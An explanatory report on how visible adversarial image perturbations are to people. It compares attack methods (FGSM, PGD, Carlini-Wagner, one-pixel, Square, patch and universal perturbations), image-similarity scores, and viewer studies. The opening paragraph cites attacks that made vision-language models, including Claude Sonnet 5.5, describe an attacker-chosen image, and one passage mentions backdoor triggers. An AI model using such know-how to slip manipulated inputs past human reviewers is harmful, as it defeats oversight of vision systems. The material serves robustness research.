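# Perceptibility of adversarial image perturbations: how people see uniform and irregular noise

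## Adversarial perturbations and the patterns they leave in an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, made to an image so that a computer vision model misreads it. A person still sees a panda in an altered photograph of one, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and co-workers first described the effect in the early 2010s, and newer models are still vulnerable to it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues found that faint noise made GPT-6 Astra describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, in 60% of tests. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 97%.

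Most people who make adversarial perturbations want them to go unnoticed, and their papers usually cite a similarity score between the original and altered images as evidence that they do. Viewers often disagree with these scores, which mostly measure how much an image has changed. Whether people notice a change also depends on how it is arranged, such as whether it covers the whole picture or only one corner, and whether it looks like film grain or a row of stripes.

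### Pixels, values and the budget

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). Researchers usually crop photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used as a standard test, to 224 by 224 pixels, so a model receives each one as a list of 150,528 numbers. The perturbation is the altered list minus the original, value by value. If a pixel on a grey wall goes from (120, 118, 115) to (128, 110, 115), the perturbation there is (+8, −8, 0).

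An attacker normally sets a budget in advance, called epsilon (ε), which is the most that any pixel value may change. On a scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the scale. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because attack software clips everything to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The same budget may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the scale a paper uses. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 8/255 as the default when comparing 20 attacks. Zhao and colleagues mostly used 16/255, and at 4/255 their attack stayed weak on the GPT-6 models.

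*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common norms for measuring the size of a perturbation. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L-infinity is the largest single change. A budget is a cap on L-infinity, so it doesn't limit how many pixels can change.

A limit of 8/255 lets each color value in an image change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which allows many different patterns. Adding 8 to every value makes the picture slightly brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each value makes it grainy. Both are evenly spread noise, which has about the same strength everywhere. Changing values by the full 8 steps in only one corner produces concentrated noise, which is stronger in some places than in others. In this report, "uniform" mainly means evenly spread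 and "irregular" mainly means concentrated, though people also call noise uniform when its pattern repeats regularly, which is a separate property.

### What each kind of attack leaves behind

The most common attacks begin with the model's gradient, a calculation that shows, for every value in the image, which direction of change would increase the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which ignores how large each gradient is and keeps only its sign:

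perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each value in an image in the direction that increases the model's error. Nearly every value moves by the full budget, which adds fine coloured grain to the whole picture, as strong over a blank sky as over a hedge. *Hide and Seek* measured FGSM at a budget of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale and found that it altered 99% of the values, by 7.6 steps on average. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used a much smaller perturbation on its panda image, a single step.

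*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method. PGD takes many small sign steps where FGSM takes one, and after each step it brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it. The grain still covers the whole picture, but it is weaker because many values finish short of the limit. At the same budget of 8, values change by 5.3 on average. PGD is still in regular use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack, and the 2026 attack on GPT-6 Astra ends each round with a PGD-style update.

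Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest perturbation that still produces the wrong label, rather than working within a fixed budget. It does this by minimising the size of the change together with a penalty for failing to mislead the model. The resulting noise is usually very faint. In *Hide and Seek* it averaged 1.2 steps and left about a third of the values untouched. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner misled a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step out of 255. The noise is also less even than FGSM's. Perturbations found under an L2 limit tend to change some pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *Square Attack* (2019).

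The most concentrated attacks alter a handful of pixels and put no limit on how much each one changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, repeatedly recombined candidate changes to one pixel and kept those that misled the model most. Changing one pixel was enough to push 68% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images, into at least one wrong category, and 16% of ImageNet pictures. The changed pixel looks like a speck in the wrong colour. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show a photograph in which only 0.04% of the pixels differ, but those pixels are clearly visible because their colour is unrelated to that of their neighbours.

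Block noise comes from attackers who have no access to the model's internals and can only submit images and read the scores. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the pixel values by the full budget. It then tries squares at random positions, large ones first and smaller ones later, and keeps a square only if it moves the classifier closer to an error. This leaves a faint patchwork of flat tinted squares and leftover stripes. The noise is about equally strong across the image, since almost every value is at the limit, but its pattern is coarse and has sharp edges. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, count it among the easily detectable kinds.

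In a patch attack, the attacker ignores the perturbation budget and completely repaints one small region of the image, or places a printed design next to the real object. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives the example of a sticker beside a banana that makes a classifier report a toaster. Anyone can see the sticker, but they may take it for an ordinary one. Some patches are used in backdoor attacks, in which the attacker has tampered with the model beforehand so that it reacts to a particular mark, such as a black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner.

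Apart from patches, the perturbations described so far are each made for one picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern that works on nearly any picture. Their procedure goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the procedure adds the smallest extra change that does so, then trims the total back to the limit. With a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the classifier. Magnified, such a pattern resembles a busy printed texture. "Universal" means that the same pattern is used on every image, and the noise within it need not be uniform.

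In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) found that the type of limit placed on a perturbation largely determined whether the noise was concentrated or evenly spread. They trained a neural network to generate perturbations that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Once trained, it could produce new ones in milliseconds. Under an L2 limit, it generated a universal pattern with a bird-like shape in the top left corner, while under an L-infinity limit of 10 it spread the noise over all the pixels. Liu and colleagues, in the stealthiness study, note that generator-made noise often leaves visible artefacts. Newer attacks change an image generator's compressed code for a picture, and in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) this produces smooth noise made mostly of broad, gradual variations.

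Some attacks shift the hue and saturation of the whole image, warp it slightly, or recolour an object, such as turning a blue umbrella red, rather than adding noise in the ordinary sense. *TRAIL* (2025) and much of the literature call these attacks unrestricted because they have no cap on pixel changes. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also includes changes of rotation and style. The result looks like another plausible photograph, and a viewer may have nothing to spot without the original for comparison. *SCOOTER* (2025) therefore defines imperceptibility for such images by whether they pass as members of the collection the originals came from.

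### Who needs the change to go unseen

The usual reason given for making perturbations hard to see is that a person might check the images. An administrator who looks through a training set may notice altered pictures, and a driver may report a strange design on a traffic sign before it causes an accident. Borji doubts that this justifies so much attention to invisible noise, because nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale. A face-verification service that handles millions of pictures, for example, exists so that people don't have to check them. The objection is fair for unattended systems, where an attacker can pick a moment when no one is looking, but it is weaker where people review images routinely or in response to complaints.

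Whether the noise reveals that a picture has been altered matters little to people who add it to their own pictures. Artists use tools such as Glaze to keep image generators from copying their style, and photo owners can do the same against face-swapping software. They have to publish the altered picture and want it to look good, so even noise that doesn't reveal the alteration can be too much for them. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) therefore showed viewers altered and original pictures to find out whether the changes were conspicuous and whether they harmed image quality.

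### Measuring the change and asking people

Four scores turn up in most papers:

- MSE, the mean squared error, averages the squared differences between the two images, so 0 means identical.
- PSNR puts the same error on a decibel scale on which higher means closer to the original.
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and 1 means identical.
- LPIPS is a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network and fitted to human similarity judgments, and 0 means identical.

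In *Hide and Seek*, FGSM at a budget of 8 had an MSE of 59, a PSNR of 30.4, an SSIM of 0.928 and an LPIPS of 0.011. The Carlini-Wagner attack distorted the image less by all four measures, with an MSE of 3.7, a PSNR of 44.3, an SSIM of 0.996 and an LPIPS of 0.0002. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine scores side by side because individual scores can disagree on adversarial images.

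Studies with viewers have their own measures. In an invented example, four viewers each rate five altered pictures from 1 (the change is very annoying) to 5 (no change visible), and separately answer whether each picture has been altered.

| Picture | Four ratings | Mean opinion score | Answers "altered" | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.75 | 1 of 4 | 44 |
| B | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.25 | 1 of 4 | 26 |
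| C | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.50 | 2 of 4 | 34 |
| D | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.25 | 4 of 4 | 31 |
| E | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 4 of 4 | 28 |

The mean opinion score is the average of the ratings for one picture. In the stealthiness study, Liu and colleagues had 15 people rate each image and discarded stray ratings before averaging.

The detection rate is the share of answers about altered pictures that call them altered, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. That number means little by itself because some viewers also call untouched pictures altered, so the same people should see both. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight viewers accepted 91.5% of the untouched images as original and wrongly flagged the other 8.5%, which is the baseline for judging the detection rate.

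Rank correlation measures how closely a score's ordering of pictures matches the viewers' ordering. If viewers rank five pictures A, B, C, D, E from best to worst and PSNR ranks them A, C, D, E, B, then B is three places off and C, D and E are each one place off. The squares of these gaps add up to 12, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 12 / (5 × 24) = 0.4, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. B could be a photograph whose whole content has moved one pixel to the side, a change that Borji notes people hardly see although its pixel distance is large. Without B, both orderings are the same and the correlation is 1. A score's correlation with viewers therefore depends heavily on which kinds of change a study includes.

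Such reversals also happen with real images. Liu and colleagues' stealthiness study shows a photograph with FGSM noise at a budget of 0.04, roughly 10 steps, next to a version altered by a generator that displaces pixels. The FGSM picture has the higher PSNR, 28.4 against 27.4 decibels, but viewers rated it lower, 0.33 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. This raises the question of which properties of a perturbation, besides its size, make people see it or object to it, and which common scores measure those properties.

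## Noticing a change, minding it and suspecting it

Researchers often call adversarial noise "imperceptible", which can mean four different things. Suppose someone adds light grain to a photograph of a beach by moving every colour value up or down a few steps.

- People can't tell the altered picture from the original. The grain passes this test if viewers who see both versions do no better than guessing when they pick the grainy one.
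- People see a difference but don't mind it. Someone may spot the grain in the sky and still be happy to frame the picture.
- People find nothing suspicious when they see the picture alone. Even obvious grain can pass, because photographs taken in dim light are grainy too.
- The noise sways people's judgment without their being aware of it. They may lean towards one answer about the picture while feeling that they are guessing.

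A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hardly anyone would mind a single bright green pixel in the sand, but a careful viewer might wonder how it got there.

Some recent papers avoid claiming that their changes are invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its noise, at a budget of 8/255, as small but sometimes visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, notes that a low LPIPS score is evidence of little measured distortion, but not that the change is too faint to see, which only tests with viewers can show.

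### The smallest change people notice

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a viewer reliably detects. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) defines it instead as the largest change that people can't perceive. An experimenter can find it by adjusting the noise during the test. They show the beach with and without grain, strengthening the grain whenever the viewer misses it and weakening it whenever the viewer sees it. After enough rounds, the strength settles around the viewer's limit.

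This procedure assumes that a higher setting always makes the noise easier to see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, found exceptions while attacking programs that score image quality. They used adversarial noise, where the software computes a new pattern at each setting. They made 32 versions of each picture rather than adjusting one pattern up and down. Fifteen people saw the original and an altered version for one second each, with half a second of grey in between, and said whether the two looked different. A version counted as below the just noticeable difference if people failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time.

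Zhang and colleagues regarded predicting this limit by computer as an open problem, because the limit depends on the picture, the kind of noise and conditions such as viewing time. A budget of 4/255 may therefore be below the limit for one photograph and above it for another.

### Picking the altered image

Yes-or-no answers also depend on the viewer's caution, since some people say "same" whenever they are in doubt. To avoid this, an experimenter can tell viewers that exactly one of two images contains noise and make them choose. Viewers who see nothing will then be right half the time by guessing. If 75% of the answers are correct, viewers saw the noise about half the time and guessed correctly on half of the rest.

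Many studies also let viewers answer that both images are the same, which makes it hard to work out the effect of guessing. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, added noise to photographs of faces so that image generators couldn't learn to imitate the person. Their 26 volunteers saw 30 side-by-side pairs at each of three perturbation budgets and answered "first", "second" or "both images are the same". Every pair contained an altered image, so the third answer was always wrong. The volunteers got 65% of pairs wrong at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255.

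Xu and colleagues conclude that the volunteers performed at chance at 4/255, because 35% correct is close to the one in three expected from random answers. But volunteers who saw no difference could answer "both are the same" instead of guessing, and the study counts that answer as an error. If they always did so, the 35% who were correct must have seen the noise. The table shows how many would have seen it under each assumption.

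| Budget | Correct answers | Saw the noise, if everyone else said "same" | Saw the noise, if everyone else answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 8/255 | 61% | 61% | 41% |
| 16/255 | 88% | 88% | 82% |

The last column comes from solving correct = s + (1 − s)/3 for s, the share of answers in which the viewer saw the noise. The two assumptions give similar results at 16/255, but at 4/255 the noise may have been visible to almost nobody or to about a third of viewers. The number of "same" answers among the errors would help settle this, but the study reports only the total.

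*IAP* (2025) hints at how people answer when they see nothing and are free to say so. Its attack hides the changes in a small patch of the image. The 28 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked altered. They picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of IAP's pairs, against 94.5% for a rival patch attack called MPGD. Because 4.2% is far below a third, Xu and colleagues' 35% probably includes some people who did see the noise. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu and colleagues asked which image was perturbed, which may have encouraged guessing.

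### How much noise people will accept

Rating scales separate seeing the noise from minding it. On the common five-grade impairment scale, 5 means imperceptible, 4 perceptible but not annoying, 3 slightly annoying, 2 annoying and 1 very annoying. Averaging the grades into a mean opinion score can hide this distinction. A mean of 3.5 may come from two viewers who answered 3 and two who answered 4, or from two who saw no noise and two who found it annoying.

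Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, used a shorter scale that runs the other way: 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible difference that isn't annoying and 3 for an annoying one. They were attacking programs that locate a person's joints in a photograph. In their viewer study, 36 people rated 31 pairs of images, with the original always on the left. The mean rating rose with the budget:

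| Budget (steps out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 2.54 | 2.86 |

Shah and colleagues fitted a bell curve to these ratings and estimated that noise at a budget of 8 had a 48% chance of being visible to a random viewer and a 10% chance of annoying them. But a bell curve doesn't suit a scale with only three grades. At a budget of 32, the curve gives a 37% chance of annoyance, but a mean of 2.86 is only possible if at least 86% of the ratings were 3. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the ratings at 16 were 3, although the curve gives 25%. At a budget of 8, the mean is consistent with any share of 3s from none to almost half.

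How much noise people accept also depends on what they get in return. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,156 people from the artist community about the noise that their tool, Glaze, adds to artwork to protect it from imitation. Each person saw three pairs of original and protected artworks and said how willing they were to post the protected version on their website instead of the original. Glaze limits its noise by LPIPS rather than by a budget per colour value. At a limit of 0.03, 94.3% were willing or very willing. At 0.05 the share was over 92%, and Shan and colleagues conclude that these artists found the noise small enough not to disrupt the value of their art.

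Even at 0.2, where the noise is clearly visible, 32.8% were willing. One artist wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% of the artists had already put up with visible measures such as watermarks or reduced resolution. The survey therefore measures whether artists would accept the noise in exchange for protection, and it can't show whether they noticed it. They had also just answered questions about AI copying, which most of them saw as a threat to their work. People without that worry might be less willing to accept the same noise on their holiday photographs.

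### Judging an image on its own

People often have no original to compare an image with. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people online whether each of 50 bird photographs contained adversarial noise. Every set held ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and the others with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but recognised the noise more often than not at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka argue that 8/255, a very common budget in research, may be too easy to notice, and that fainter attacks are more dangerous because people miss them.

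Several features of the survey probably made the noise easier to find than it would be in daily life. The instructions showed examples of clean and noisy pictures, so people knew what to look for. Four out of five pictures contained noise, and each bird appeared in all five versions, so people could compare them from memory. Detection rates need correcting for false alarms. If viewers flag 20% of untouched pictures and 60% of altered ones, they actually saw the noise in about half of the altered ones, since (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

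Zhao and colleagues tested budgets of up to 16/255 and concluded from pixel norms and their own viewer study that their attack's noise remains hard to detect. They used a different attack and different pictures, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Influence without awareness

Noise that people can't point to may still affect their answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The noise pushed computer models towards "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other. Participants had unlimited time to say which copy looked more like a cat. Neither does, so they should choose each copy half the time if the noise has no effect on them.

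With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy favoured by the noise on 52% of trials. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew as larger changes were allowed. A neural network that was not used to make the noise chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, which is the main evidence that they were unaware of the influence.

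To rule out that people were simply choosing the cleaner-looking copy, the researchers sometimes asked about the other category, and answers to the same pair then shifted towards the other copy. In a separate experiment with 396 people, one copy carried the original noise and the other carried the same noise flipped from left to right. Flipping keeps the noise equally strong but breaks its match with the photograph, and people still leaned towards the unflipped version. The unflipped version also looked more distorted in a further check, although this didn't explain the choices. Noise can therefore influence people's choices even when they can see it.

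Earlier, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people rarely agreed with the labels networks gave to adversarial images. Agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The 2023 paired design is less open to this objection because both copies come from the same photograph, but it showed a much weaker effect in people than the one seen in machines.

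Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 14 people as they looked at pictures with adversarial noise, random noise or no noise (*Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*). Brain activity differed slightly between adversarial and random noise, but people sorted living from non-living things equally well in every condition. The adversarial noise had a budget of 48 steps, far larger than in most attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the brain responds to noise too faint to see.

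### Screen size, enlargement and viewing distance

The same noise can be visible on one screen and invisible on another, because its visibility depends on how large the pattern appears. Vision researchers measure apparent size in degrees of the visual field. In a laboratory experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, viewers sat 61 cm from an image 15.24 cm wide, which covered 14.2 degrees. Zhang and colleagues seated their viewers at about the same distance from a 24-inch screen. At one image pixel per screen pixel, a picture 256 pixels wide would be about 7 cm wide on that screen and cover just under 7 degrees.

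A 256-pixel picture therefore looks about twice as large in the first set-up as in the second, and its grain twice as coarse. The finest possible grain, which alternates from one pixel to the next, has a spatial frequency of about 9 cycles per degree in the first set-up and about 19 in the second. People see contrast best at a few cycles per degree and lose sensitivity as patterns get finer, so the enlarged grain is easier to see. Halving the viewing distance has the same effect as doubling the picture's size. Xu and colleagues could see their noise above 8/255 when they zoomed in.

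Shrinking a picture does the opposite, and it can also remove some of the noise. If software halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, random grain loses about half its strength. Coarse patches remain because their neighbouring pixels have changed in the same direction.

Online studies have little control over viewing conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues required participants in their online experiments to use a computer rather than a phone, but participants still chose their own screen and seat. Laboratory studies can fix the conditions. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, for example, used a single room, a 27-inch screen and two seconds per image. The results apply to those conditions, and someone who has longer to look or enlarges the picture may notice more.

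## Why MSE, PSNR and pixel norms ignore where a change falls

MSE, PSNR and pixel norms depend on the sizes of the pixel changes, not their positions. The same changes therefore get the same score whether they are gathered on a face or scattered over a lawn. The scores also stay the same when a viewer moves closer to the screen, even though this can make the noise visible.

### The formulas

If a picture has n values (65,536 for a grey one of 256 by 256 pixels) and a perturbation changes them by δ₁, δ₂ and so on up to δₙ, the scores are:

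MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Lp = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

If three values change by 3, −4 and 0, L1 (the sum of the sizes of the changes) is 7, L2 is 5 and L3 is about 4.5. A higher p gives more weight to the biggest changes, and L∞ is the size of the largest one, 4. L0 doesn't follow the formula and instead counts the values that changed, here 2.

PSNR is L2 on another scale. L2 squared is n times the MSE, so the PSNR formula becomes:

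PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255√n / L2)

For images of the same size, a lower L2 means a higher PSNR, and halving every pixel change raises PSNR by about 6 decibels. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, note that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different ranges of values but otherwise adds no information to MSE.

The average PSNR over many pictures can differ from the PSNR calculated from their average MSE. In *Hide and Seek*, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average MSE of 3.7 corresponds to 42.4 decibels, but the study reported 44.3. It probably calculated PSNR for each picture and then averaged the results, and a few pictures with almost no noise can raise that average a lot.

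### Shuffling the noise

Randomly shuffling a perturbation's individual values among the pixels leaves MSE, PSNR and every Lp norm unchanged, because a sum is the same in any order. The only exception is when a value lands on a pixel too dark or too bright to take it, so the software has to clip it.

Wang and Bovik use a photograph and a noisy copy of it to show how much the location of a change matters. They sorted the photograph's pixels by brightness into a smooth ramp from dark to light, then rearranged the noisy copy's pixels in the same way. The sorted pair has the same MSE as the original pair, but the noise looks much heavier on the sorted version.

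They identify three further assumptions behind MSE and the norms, and reject them all for pictures:

- It doesn't matter how the noise relates to the picture. They added one error pattern, built to match the first photograph, to two photographs. The second looked far more distorted.
- The direction of each change doesn't matter. A constant shift of 20 steps and random changes of plus or minus 20 both have an MSE of 400, but they look very different.
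- Every pixel is equally important, although noise that looks severe on a face can be negligible in a textured area.

A well-known illustration uses six altered versions of a portrait of Einstein. One has more contrast, one is brighter, and the others have random noise, scattered specks, heavy JPEG compression or blur. All six have an MSE between 306 and 313, or a PSNR of about 23 decibels, but their quality plainly differs. Copies shifted slightly to the side have a much higher MSE, about 870, and hardly look worse than the original.

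### Four patterns with one PSNR

Four patterns on a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels show the same thing at the strength of a typical attack. All of them have an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 decibels:

| Pattern | Values changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random +4 or −4 at every pixel | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 161 | 4 |
| +4 at every pixel | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 161 | 4 |
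| Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each at +4 or −4 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 161 | 4 |
| Random +16 or −16 inside one 64 by 64 square | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 256 | 16 |

The first pattern looks like faint grain, the second only brightens the picture slightly, and the third leaves a patchwork that is easiest to see in a clear sky. All three have the same pixel norm for every value of p.

The norms do distinguish the square of strong noise from the other changes, but it is the smallest of the four by L0 and L1 and the largest by L3 and L-infinity. These differences come only from how many values change and by how much. If the 4,096 strong changes were scattered over the whole picture, every number in the last row would stay the same, although viewers would see sparse specks instead of a noisy square. Moving the square from a corner of the background to someone's eyes wouldn't change the numbers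 either.

### An experiment on when people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any pixel norm matches what people notice. They surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 of which used pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

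The study tested the claim that one value of p works for every picture. Under this claim, each picture may have its own threshold, but people should notice a change if and only if its Lp norm reaches that threshold. Earlier tests had covered only L0, L2 and L-infinity, on thumbnails.

They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and changed each one in ten ways. Two were FGSM and PGD noise made to mislead a classifier called Inception V3. The other eight were artificial patterns:

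- a single red value, either at the centre or at a random place
- 288 red values, either scattered at random or placed around the animal's eyes
- all three colours of 96 pixels, which also makes 288 values, either scattered or in a central box of 8 by 12 pixels
- all the values in a central box of 101 by 101 pixels, or in the whole picture

In the artificial patterns, every chosen value moved the same number of steps towards the middle of the scale. Values below 128 went up and the others went down.

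Participants started from the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They could go back, and they submitted the picture when it first looked different to them. Those who saw no difference after 128 steps of an artificial pattern could give up. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and added four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They kept only the 42 who responded within two steps of that point in all four trials.

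The artificial patterns allow a neat test. If a pattern changes s values by a steps each, its Lp norm is a · s^(1/p). Two patterns that change the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same step, whichever p is right. A single pair with clearly different thresholds is enough to rule out every norm, and Sen and colleagues found more than one. The table gives the median thresholds for several patterns, with the PSNR worked out from them:

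| Picture | Change | Values changed | Median threshold (steps) | PSNR at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62 | 42.0 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 46.5 |
| Cat | Central box, 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 | 46.9 |
| Cat | Central box, 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 | 36.0 |
| Panda | Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 42.6 |
| Panda | All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 48.0 |
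| Panda | Central box, 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 42.0 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 28.6 |

In the cat image, people noticed red dots around the eyes at 37 steps but did not notice scattered red dots until 62. Sen and colleagues had expected this, since people look at eyes. In the panda image, changes to all three colour values of a pixel were easier to see than the same number of changes to red values alone, spread over three times as many pixels. Both differences were statistically reliable.

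The two large changes to the panda show more directly that the norms don't match perception. People noticed the central box at 6 steps, but the whole-picture change only at 9.5. The whole-picture change at 9.5 steps alters more values, and each by more, so it is larger in every norm. If norms matched perception, people would have noticed it at a smaller step than the box. At these thresholds, the PSNR was 42.0 decibels for the box and 28.6 for the whole-picture change.

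The whole-picture change is hard to notice because it lowers the contrast, making dark areas a little lighter and light areas a little darker, as in a faded print. At 9 steps, the full range of 0 to 255 shrinks to 9 to 246. The change adds no grain and hardly any edges, except where a smooth area crosses the middle of the scale. There, a value of 127 rises to 136 while its neighbour at 128 falls to 119. The central box fades only part of the picture, so it has a border, and Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black and white fur made this border stand out.

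The macaw image shows a similar gap between fading and real adversarial noise. PGD noise became noticeable at an L2 of about 1,049 (a PSNR of 42.0 decibels), while fading the whole picture became noticeable only at 4,402 (29.5 decibels).

### How a fixed budget goes wrong

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same experiment to show two kinds of mistake that a budget of 8 steps can cause.

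The small central box on the cat goes far over the budget, but half of the viewers didn't notice it until 35 steps. Inception V3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20 steps on. Between 20 and 35 steps, the attack succeeds and a typical viewer would miss it, as would a defender who prepares only for changes of up to 8 steps.

The budget also allows some changes that people can see. People noticed FGSM noise on the panda at 4 steps, half the budget. Lowering the budget to 4 would fix that case but exclude even more changes like the one to the cat. Sen and colleagues conclude that there may be no single budget that suits all patterns.

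They also measured how far off each norm is by calculating, for every pattern, the norm at which people noticed the change. They then divided the largest result by the smallest, which would give 1 for a perfect measure.

| Norm | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |

For L1, the ratios were in the tens or hundreds of thousands. PSNR expresses L2 in decibels, so the panda's L2 ratio of 142.6 is a gap of about 43 decibels. Fading the whole picture was just noticeable at 28.6 decibels, and changing a single red value was just noticeable at about 72.

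These ratios exclude participants who gave up, which happened in about half of the trials with a single red value. Sen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the lower quartile, the step by which a quarter of the participants had noticed the change, and counted those who gave up as never noticing. L3 then did better than L-infinity on the macaw (5.7 against 21.6) and the cat (7.6 against 24.2), but L-infinity was still slightly better on the panda.

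### Why the 3-norm came closest

In their 2019 analysis, Sen and colleagues found that L3 fitted people's thresholds best. To put all the norms on one scale, they divided the norm of each just noticeable change by the norm of the original picture, then looked for the norm whose results varied least. The ranking may depend partly on this scaling, but the thresholds themselves also suggest a norm near L3.

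The large central box on the cat has 106 times as many values as the small one. Under L2, the threshold should fall by a factor of about 10, the square root of 106. Under L3 it should fall by a factor of 4.7, and under L-infinity it shouldn't fall at all, because only the largest change counts. It fell from 35 steps to 12, a factor of 2.9, which corresponds to a p of about 4.4. On the panda, the threshold fell from 31 steps for the 96 scattered pixels to 6 for the large box, a factor of 5.2 and a p of about 2.8. Changing more pixels makes a change easier to see, but by less than L2 predicts.

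Vision scientists use the same formula, which they call Minkowski summation, to predict how well people detect a pattern from how well they detect its parts. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) reports that an exponent of about 3.5 works best for gratings (patterns of soft-edged stripes). Earlier work on detecting objects against natural backgrounds had used 4.

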